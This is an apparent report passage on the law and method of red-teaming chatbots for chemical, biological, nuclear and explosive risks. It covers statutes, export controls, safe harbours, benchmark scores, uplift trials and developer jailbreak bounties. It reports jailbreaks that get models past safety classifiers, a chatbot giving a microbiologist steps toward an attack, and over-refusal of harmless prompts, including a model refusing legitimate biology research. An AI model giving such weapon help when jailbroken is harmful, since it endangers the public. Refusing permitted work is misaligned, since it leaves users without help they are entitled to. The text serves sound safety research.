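His point about compilation is still relevant to chatbots because he gave weight to the skill of selecting the right facts from a large literature, and a language model may do that for its user. A tester should not assume that a reply is free to share because every sentence in it appears somewhere online. Asking for a technical check can also carry legal risk, since the government's objections began with its review of the draft that the magazine wanted checked.

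### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) in title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers all five letters of CBRNE. It applies to anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information on the subject. The person commits a crime only in one of two situations:

- The person intends the information to be used for, or to further, a federal crime of violence.
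- The person gives the information to someone while knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way.

Congress passed the law after the Oklahoma City bombing. Within hours of the attack, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The maximum sentence is 20 years, and email probably counts as distribution. The statute covers information that relates even "in part" to making or using a weapon, and its text does not require the information to be accurate, so a tester can't rely on a model's reply being incomplete or wrong to stay within the law.

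Both offences depend on what the person sharing the material intends or knows, and this protects an honest tester. Suppose a researcher emails a transcript about explosives to a colleague who will score it for a paper. The researcher does not intend a bombing and does not know of anyone who does, so neither offence applies. The second offence would apply if the researcher sent the same file to a forum member who had announced a plan to attack a building.

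Posting the transcript for strangers is a harder case because the second offence requires knowledge of what a particular recipient intends. A general fear that someone may misuse the text seems to fall short of that. The First Amendment also limits how broadly a court can read the statute. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision, the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent crime and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that later cases may give the government more flexibility when someone instructs particular people in a specific offence. Section 842(p) therefore poses little threat to careful research, though it may also do little to stop careless publication.

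### Export controls on information

Testers are most likely to break the law by accident when they violate export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items and the technology needed to develop, produce or use them. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related "technical data".

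Under section 734.13 of the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A university may therefore need a licence before letting a visiting student read a controlled transcript on a laboratory screen, depending on the information and the student's country. US permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons.

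Both sets of rules leave out much ordinary science. The ITAR definition of technical data, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain. Published information is generally outside the EAR too. But UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases*, a university guide, warns that helping a foreign person design or produce a military item may be a controlled "defense service" even if some of the information is public. The State Department has also argued that putting technical data into the public domain can itself require authorization, a position that publishers of gun designs have challenged in court.

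The fundamental research exclusion is the most useful one for universities. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, from a US national laboratory, quotes the EAR definition, which covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the test is whether the researchers intend to publish, so a journal doesn't have to accept the work.

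CBRNE red-teaming is a poor fit for this exclusion. According to LBNL, another national laboratory, a project loses the exclusion if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the team accepts restrictions on its members' citizenship. A tester who signs a developer's NDA may therefore give up the exclusion along with the right to publish. The EAR allow a brief review to protect patents or a sponsor's proprietary information, but an indefinite veto by the developer goes well beyond that.

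Voluntarily withholding the text causes a similar problem. BIS, in *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, limits the exclusion to material that is "intended to be published". If a team plans to publish its success rates but keep the model's replies private, the success rates still count as fundamental research, but the replies may not. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled technology released to the team for the research.

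Under the EAR, a researcher may need a licence to email a model's dangerous reply to one foreign co-author, yet the same text would generally fall outside the regulations once published. The rules are meant to control transfers to foreign countries without obstructing open science, and they are a poor guide to whether publication is safe.

### British and European rules

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 applies earlier in the process than any of the American rules. It is an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing it. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

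Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature gives practical assistance to terrorists, which excludes everyday information such as a street map. A chatbot's instructions for making a bomb could easily meet that test.

A researcher's main protection is the reasonable excuse defence. The 2019 amendments state that a person has a reasonable excuse if they were doing academic research or journalism, or if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A university researcher with a written study plan is in a good position. An unaffiliated hobbyist who tests chatbots at home may still have a reasonable excuse,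 but will find it harder to show that the work was academic research.

In Britain, a person can commit an offence under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 by distributing material useful to terrorists while reckless about whether doing so will assist them. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge that section 842(p) requires, so a British author who posts a full transcript faces more legal risk than an American one.

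The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, is an export-control law covering listed goods, software and technology, and does not make possessing them an offence. Emailing listed technology to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Most transfers between member states need no authorization, but transfers of the most sensitive items do. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, but helping a non-EU resident who is temporarily in the EU can count as technical assistance.

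The EU controls on technology exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The research exclusion covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, not work directed at a practical aim. Testing whether a company's safeguard works is fairly practical, so the exclusion may not cover it. Exporting even unlisted technology requires authorization if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authorities.

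### Does model output count as controlled information?

None of these laws has a clear rule for text that a model generates, but there is a strong case for treating it like any other text. The definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on certain subjects, and export laws cover technology whether a person explains it or a machine prints it. If a chatbot produced an accurate and secret weapon design, it would be strange for the law not to control the design just because no human had written it.

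At least three questions remain open, however. One is who generated the information. The tester wrote the prompt, the developer built the model, and the model may have learned the substance from public documents. The Energy Department's rules apply to people who generate potential Restricted Data, so the answer could determine who has to seek a review.

The accuracy of a model's reply may also affect whether export controls apply to it. Export controls on technology cover information needed to make or use a controlled item, and a wrong reply, however confident, is arguably not needed for either. But a tester without the relevant expertise can't safely rely on this argument, because they may not be able to tell whether the reply is wrong.

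It's also unclear whether the output of a public model is already public. A tester could argue that it is, because anyone with an account can get the same reply. That argument is weak if the reply requires a jailbreak, since the developer built safeguards to keep the information from users. It is stronger if anyone can download the model's weights, but publishing the weights is different from publishing every answer they could produce. In 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, but an action against a model does not settle the legal status of a tester's transcript.

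### Usage policies and safe harbours

A tester can comply with every statute and still break a contract. Anthropic bans unauthorized jailbreaking, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing for harmful outputs generally violates developers' usage policies. Losing an account can end a study halfway through, and a researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

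*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers voluntarily make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action by the company, provided the researcher followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account termination. The technical commitment matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model.

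The most important condition, in their view, is that a company should not decide "at the sole discretion" of its own staff whether a researcher acted in good faith. They found that Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power. A developer could fairly reply that a person seeking a weapon can also claim to be a researcher, and that it can hardly wait to find out when the request involves CBRNE. Registering researchers before the test would answer much of this objection. The developer would know whose account was producing the alarming prompts, and an independent body could settle disputes about good faith.

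Developers have granted much less than this. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. To report CBRN findings, a tester had to be admitted to a bug bounty and sign an NDA. Anthropic let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without an NDA, but had no equivalent channel for CBRN. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly protect jailbreak research, because they apply to security channels that often exclude jailbreaks.

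Even under a generous safe harbour, a company can give up only its own right to sue a tester or close their account. It can't promise that a prosecutor or an export-control agency won't take action.

### A transcript the team cannot assess

Suppose a team at an American university jailbreaks a public chatbot and receives two pages about a toxic chemical. Nobody on the team is a chemist, so they can't tell whether the reply covers industrial safety, describes a working weapon or is nonsense. One co-author is a British citizen at a university in London. The team wants to publish its success rates but not the transcript.

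Section 842(p) concerns teaching and distribution, so keeping the file in the United States is not an offence under it. The deemed-export rule may still apply if a foreign student opens the file in a shared folder, because the file may contain controlled technology. The team should keep one encrypted copy and restrict access until the university's export-control office has given its advice. If the London co-author holds a copy, section 58 applies to possession, and a dated study plan would help show that the purpose was academic research. The team should also check whether the developer authorized the test.

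Emailing the transcript to London is an export if the transcript contains controlled technology. It is doubtful that the fundamental-research exclusion applies, because the team has already decided not to publish the text. A separate EAR provision, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), lets authors send material submitted for publication to "domestic or foreign co-authors", but it does not clearly cover a transcript they plan to withhold. The co-author can work on the statistics from a table that records each test as a refusal or a harmful reply, so the team may not need to send the transcript.

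**Asking an expert.** An American chemist at the same university can read the file without any export taking place. Sending it to a chemist in London would be an export, so the team would again have to check whether the rules allow it. Either expert should give the team a short verdict without correcting the text, because the corrections could be controlled information even if the original was useless.

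A nuclear transcript would be harder to review. The Energy Department's rules, as published in the eCFR, forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. An unpublished transcript may not count as open literature, but scientists with security clearances, who are best able to judge the reply, have little reason to risk discussing it. The team can send the department's classification director a question about procedure, and the department tries to answer within 60 days. The first letter should describe the problem without including the transcript.

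**Publishing.** The success rates are ordinary research results, and the team can share them with the co-author and a journal unless an NDA forbids it. The export rules for printing the transcript depend on the chemical. If it is an industrial chemical, publication would generally take the information outside the EAR. If it is a military agent, the ITAR may apply, and the State Department may expect the team to seek authorization first. The London co-author would also have to consider the recklessness offence. Until a chemist has assessed the reply, the team can't tell which of these rules applies and has no sound legal basis for printing the transcript.

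## Designing a test and reading its result

The university team in the last example ended up with a transcript that it could neither assess nor safely send. A different test design could have avoided much of that trouble. A team that only wants to know whether a safeguard holds needs requests that the model should decline and a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the model declined them. It can run this test without getting a correct answer about a weapon.

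Testing whether a model's replies would help anyone is separate from measuring how often attacks succeed, and it usually requires human volunteers. People easily confuse the two because both produce a percentage, and "90% of attacks succeeded" sounds like a measure of danger.

### Keeping dangerous text out of the test

The simplest precaution is to use only unclassified information, as Knight and colleagues did in FORTRESS, the Scale AI benchmark. This keeps secrets out of the questions, but the answers might still contain them, since a model may combine public facts into something more useful than any one of them. Because of this restriction, a good score also doesn't show how the model would handle a question that only a weapons laboratory could write.

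A tester can also use a proxy, a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. The school could tell its chatbot to guard last year's exam answers as if the exam were next week. If a trick gets the old answers out, it would probably get the new ones out too, and the test leaks nothing secret. Government work on nuclear safeguards uses synthetic prompts for a similar reason, and laboratory researchers can ask volunteers to produce a harmless virus. But the real subject may have protection that the proxy lacks. If a developer runs an additional classifier on biology, a jailbreak that works on exam answers may fail on a pathogen, and the tester would overstate the problem.

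Someone still has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and anyone who reads a dangerous reply learns what it contains. The yes-or-no rubrics in FORTRESS reduce this exposure because a program can apply them to any number of replies. For the school chatbot, the rubric questions might be whether the reply states a final answer to question 4 and whether it shows the working. The team can then publish the totals without publishing the replies.

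A rubric like this records whether a reply contains certain information, but not whether that information is true. A chatbot that confidently gave the wrong answer to question 4 would still get a yes for stating an answer. Knight and colleagues aimed their questions at content that adds to what other easily accessible sources provide, but they acknowledge that their red-teamers lack the deep subject knowledge of an actual malicious actor.

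A model that refuses every prompt is useless but can get a perfect safety score, so the test also needs prompts that the model should answer. FORTRESS includes harmless prompts for this reason, and they often ask for historical or educational information.

Some of the prompts should also stay private. If a developer trains a model on published test questions, the score improves even if the model is no safer when someone words the request differently. Knight and colleagues hold back a private set for this reason, and Maple and colleagues keep the attack prompts in the MLCommons benchmark private. However, outsiders can't check whether private questions were fair.

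### FORTRESS and its scores from 2025

Experienced red-teamers wrote the FORTRESS prompts in March and April 2025, after probing models from several developers for weaknesses. A second expert reviewed each prompt. The public set has 500 adversarial prompts, 180 on CBRNE and the rest on political violence, terrorism and crime. Each adversarial prompt is paired with a harmless one.

OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro act as judges. Each judge answers every question in the rubric, and the majority answer to each question counts. A reply's harm score is the percentage of yes answers, so three out of five scores 60. The tested model's average risk score, from 0 to 100, is the average harm score over all the prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

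Knight and colleagues tested 26 models. These are some of the results:

| Model, as tested in 2025 | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 |
| Mean of all 26 models | 42.35 | 4.32 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, but it also refused more than one in five harmless questions. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost no questions, harmful or harmless. The abstract gives its over-refusal score as 0.06, which must be a slip for 0.60, because 0.06% of 500 prompts is less than one prompt. OpenAI's o1 did nearly as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risk with about a quarter of the unnecessary refusals, so developers could evidently reduce one kind of error without a matching increase in the other.

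A risk score differs from an attack success rate. A model could score 50 by answering half the prompts in full and refusing the rest, or by giving half of the listed content in every reply. This difference matters for weapons because the developer may need to respond quite differently to a set of complete answers than to a set of vague ones.

The judge models are another source of error. On CBRNE prompts, they agreed with human graders 88.35% of the time, and all three were also among the models being tested. Knight and colleagues chose judges from different companies to limit the bias of any one model, which helps, but a difference of two or three percentage points between models is still too small to rely on.

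The paper's worst-case calculation has remained more useful than its individual scores. An attacker can choose among all the public models, so Knight and colleagues took the worst reply to each prompt from any of the 26. The average risk score rose to 89.0, compared with 78.05 for the worst single model. A well-protected model does little to stop an attacker who can ask a poorly protected one the same question.

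Developers have since replaced the models in the table, so none of its scores should appear in a claim about a current system. The trade-off remains, though. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to research a method of preparing clinical samples, while Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. This was only one prompt, but the biologist also found Claude's refusals erratic within a single model release, so a tester should repeat each prompt and record the date.

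### The Resilience Gap

FORTRESS doesn't compare a disguised request with the same request stated plainly, so it can't show how much of a model's risk score comes from the disguise. Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 around that comparison. They selected 264 plainly worded harmful requests, or seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They sent these to eight open-weight systems, first as written and then as jailbreaks. The published results cover eleven jailbreak attacks, because the team dropped a twelfth over a limitation in its automated judge.

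Across all systems and hazards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues express the change as a Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without the attack − safe-response rate under attack

The safe-response rate is 100% minus the unsafe rate. It fell from 88.92% without the attacks to 81.35% with them, a drop of 7.57 percentage points. For indiscriminate weapons, it fell from 96.35% to 82.15%, a drop of 14.20 points.

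| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Systems rarely answered plain questions about weapons, but the unsafe rate was almost five times as high under attack, so a test made up only of plain requests would have missed most of the problem. A reader needs both rates as well as the difference between them, because the difference alone can mislead. For privacy, the difference was small because the systems already handled plain requests badly, but the unsafe rate under attack was higher than for weapons.

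The gap varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three systems with at most 31 billion parameters. If the overall average of 7.57 gives all eight systems equal weight, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

A negative gap may mean that the system recognised the jailbreak and refused, which would be good news. It may also mean that the system didn't understand the disguised request, or that the judge didn't understand a disguised reply. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. They also warn that a developer could train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. They recommend reading these scores alongside measures of what the system can do.

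The result also depends on the choice of attacks and questions. The average rate of unsafe answers ranged from 12.0% for the least effective category of attack to 35.7% for the most effective. The team chose seed prompts that most of the twelve trial systems had handled safely but at least two had answered unsafely, so the seeds are not a random sample of what people ask about weapons. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues caution against treating the fall to 7.57 points as progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judges had all changed.

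### When the judge is wrong

Compared with human labels, the automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. The team tuned it that way because missing an unsafe response seemed worse than flagging a safe one.

These error rates can't be used to correct the published results, because the judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark as a whole than on the human-labelled responses. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of safe responses throughout, even a system that never gave an unsafe response would have had an unsafe rate of 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reported under attack. The false-alarm rate may have been lower because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The published figures are not enough to work out the true unsafe rate, which could be well above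 or below 18.65%.

The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled a first batch of 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled the remaining 819. For a CBRNE finding, having a human check every response that the judge flags is practical if the test is small, and it removes many false alarms before they reach the developer. The tester should also check a sample of the responses that the judge passed, to look for any it missed.

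### How little 24 prompts can show

If a tester sends 24 weapons prompts to a system, once each, and it declines them all, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be a good deal higher. A system that fails on 14.2% of such prompts would decline any one of them with probability 0.858, and all 24 with probability 0.858^24, which is about 0.025, or one time in 40.

If a system has no failures in 24 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 14.2%, so it could still fail on about one prompt in seven. With one failure, the observed rate would be 4.2% and the interval would run from about 0.1% to 21%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 370 prompts with no failures.

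Maple and colleagues ran each seed through eleven attacks, which gives 264 responses per hazard for each system. If these were independent, a clean run would lower the upper limit to 1.4%. But the responses come from 24 questions, each asked in eleven forms, and a system that firmly refuses a question in one form is more likely to refuse it in another. They therefore provide more information than 24 independent responses would, but less than 264 would.

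Pooling the systems increases the sample, but the result then describes the group rather than any one system. The 3.65% baseline for weapons corresponds to seven unsafe responses among 192, from 24 prompts to each of eight systems. That is a fair estimate for the group, but all seven could have come from a single system. The small sample is one reason Maple and colleagues do not publish hazard results for individual systems. FORTRESS has a similar weakness, with only 30 biology prompts, and its paper warns about narrow subject areas.

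Repeated attempts make a low failure rate less reassuring. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after five attempts would cut that to about 10%. A benchmark that sends single prompts doesn't account for repeated attempts or account closures, so it can overstate the risk from a well-monitored service and understate the risk from a model that attackers can run on their own computers without a limit on attempts.

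### Why attack success is not uplift

An attack success rate is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of attempts, but researchers disagree about which responses to count as harmful. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any response without an explicit refusal, some count only serious attempts to answer, and some count only responses that achieve the harmful aim. The same transcripts could give three very different rates under these definitions.

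Even a strict definition of an unsafe response may include replies that contain nothing usable. In the MLCommons benchmark, a response on weapons counts as unsafe if it gets the top score for either legitimizing or enabling the harm. A model that treated a weapons request as routine but supplied no usable information would therefore count as a failure. This rule is sensible for a test of safeguards, since the safeguard did fail, but it means a reader can't treat the total as a count of dangerous instructions.

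A jailbreak with a high success rate can provide less uplift than one with a low success rate. A jailbreak that works on 90 prompts out of 100 provides almost no uplift if all the answers are in an undergraduate textbook, while one that works only once in 100 attempts could provide a great deal if the reply solves the problem that had stopped a project.

Knowledge tests fall between the two. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with academic and other partners. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, each question describes a failed experiment, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause. The designers wanted to test practical knowledge that people usually learn from colleagues and can't easily find online. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored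 43.8%. Newer models working alone score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The questions are about ordinary laboratory problems, so no jailbreak is involved. The test measures what a model knows, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge. Hindustan Times reports that novices with access to models scored 28%, better than the experts but far below the newest models alone. The novices may have used older models, which would account for part of the difference. They probably also lost some points by asking the models the wrong questions or rejecting good answers.

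*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) directly compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks that people can do at a computer. It reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. On one set of long written questions about virology, however, the group with models scored 0.534 and the group without them scored 0.582, a difference too small to be meaningful.

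### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, which requires manual skill as well as information. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked in a laboratory in four-hour sessions without human guidance.

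The tasks were a proxy for producing a dangerous virus. Participants learned basic skills and then attempted a core sequence of three tasks that ended with producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene-therapy research. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference is one person and could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

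The trial had low statistical power, so it is weaker evidence of no effect than the two percentages suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems about right.

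In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests. Hong and colleagues report a forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated the success of both groups, especially the group with AI.

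The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could add without those filters. Members of the public might get less help from the same models, which makes the small effect more reassuring about 2025. The trial provides no evidence about jailbreaks, because the participants had no classifier to get past.

Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they had participants work on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. All the participants were beginners, so the trial can't show whether people with some university training would gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests they may, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer.

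### What developers and institutes have found since

Newer studies have mostly tested plans and instructions, because those are quicker and safer to assess than laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably produce protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A protocol is closer to laboratory work than an exam answer is, but someone still has to carry it out.

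Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a successful plan should contain. The participants had no laboratory, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

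The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the result. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 shows whether Beam adds to the existing danger, which is a reasonable question for a company about to release a model. Measuring whether either model is dangerous compared with the internet would require a different test. If each developer compares its model with the previous one, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any developer reporting a problem.

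Some experts have drawn more alarming conclusions from conversations with chatbots. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a model for a company, said it gave him steps towards an attack that he had not thought to ask about. This is strong evidence that a safeguard failed, and a specialist's alarm deserves more weight than an automated score. But Relman already had the training to judge the reply, so his experience can't show how far a novice would have got with it.

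### The marginal-risk argument

Sceptics argue that a model should be judged by how much it adds to existing risk, and that it adds little. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics pointed out that a chatbot couldn't provide knowledge that a search engine couldn't find. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded similarly to the experts' complaints, saying that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

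The argument is also about skill. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Volunteers in the laboratory trial had a similar experience. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Perhaps few people also want to carry out such an attack, and fewer still have the money and patience.

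The claim about public information is the weakest part of the developers' reassurance. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information put together in one answer and trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren also gave weight to the skill of putting scattered information together. The reassurance is also hard to reconcile with what the developers did in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

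The claim about skill is stronger, but its best evidence comes from models more than a year old. METR (2026) published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, who noted that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions before the trial began. Something prevented that knowledge from becoming finished laboratory work. Better models may change little if the obstacle was manual skill, but they could change a great deal if it was bad advice.

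*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND, found that the 2025 models had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Hong and colleagues had also found that models often recommended the wrong materials in one of the core tasks. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

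This undermines the reassuring reading of the trial, but it doesn't prove the alarming one. Bad advice was clearly part of what held novices back, and newer models give less of it. But a beginner may still carry out a correct instruction badly, so better advice in a transcript doesn't show that the beginner could complete the experiment. The sceptics are right to demand a comparison with what people could already do, but a comparison from 2025 can't show that the models of late 2026 add little. No published randomised laboratory trial has tested those models on novices.

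The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to repeat the trial with newer models, preferably with more participants, including some with basic training. But this would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers released new models in the meantime.

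## Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A tester can report a jailbreak without knowing whether it gives anyone uplift. The developer can usually find out more easily, since it can run the model without safeguards and hire specialists to read the replies. Finding somewhere to send the report is often harder. Software companies commonly take reports of flaws through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for them. Most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, and the exceptions, OpenAI and Anthropic, set strict terms.

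### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI originally excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty. In 2024, it explained on its page on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed reports of them to a separate form. In July 2025, it made an exception for biology by running a private bounty campaign on ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

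The next round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. A tester had to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first to do so would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would earn $10,000.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five questions, all on biology, and dropped the $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, so a jailbreak of the same model in the ordinary chatbot did not qualify.

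On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Anyone can apply at any time with their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. Only accepted applicants who sign an NDA can take part.

A fixed set of questions makes it fairly easy to decide who has won, but it leaves out findings that may matter more. A jailbreak that gets detailed help with a chemical weapon is now outside the challenge. One that solves a single hard step in biology would be at most a "partial win", which OpenAI might not pay for. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is little help in either case, because OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it and tells researchers to wait for private campaigns.

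*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top reward for exceptional critical flaws in conventional security is nearly $172,000, more than three times its biology reward.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic has raised its reward for jailbreaks and narrowed the subjects it covers. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas that included CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. In February 2025, it ran a week-long challenge with eight levels, each built around a CBRN-related question. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, reports that the challenge drew 339 participants and that four teams shared $55,000. Another private round followed in May, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with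 a new bug bounty program*.

The current terms are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The company pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and gets the model to answer a private set of questions. The questions concern only biological threats, although people often call the program a CBRN bounty. Anthropic sets the payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

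Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and permission to attack it, which Anthropic's usage policy otherwise forbids. In return, they may say very little publicly beyond the fact that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed, or discuss the questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may publish anything testers submit.

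Anthropic's open cyber programme, which followed the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5, has almost the opposite terms. It doesn't pay testers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it requires no NDA, lets testers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and allows them to warn other developers.

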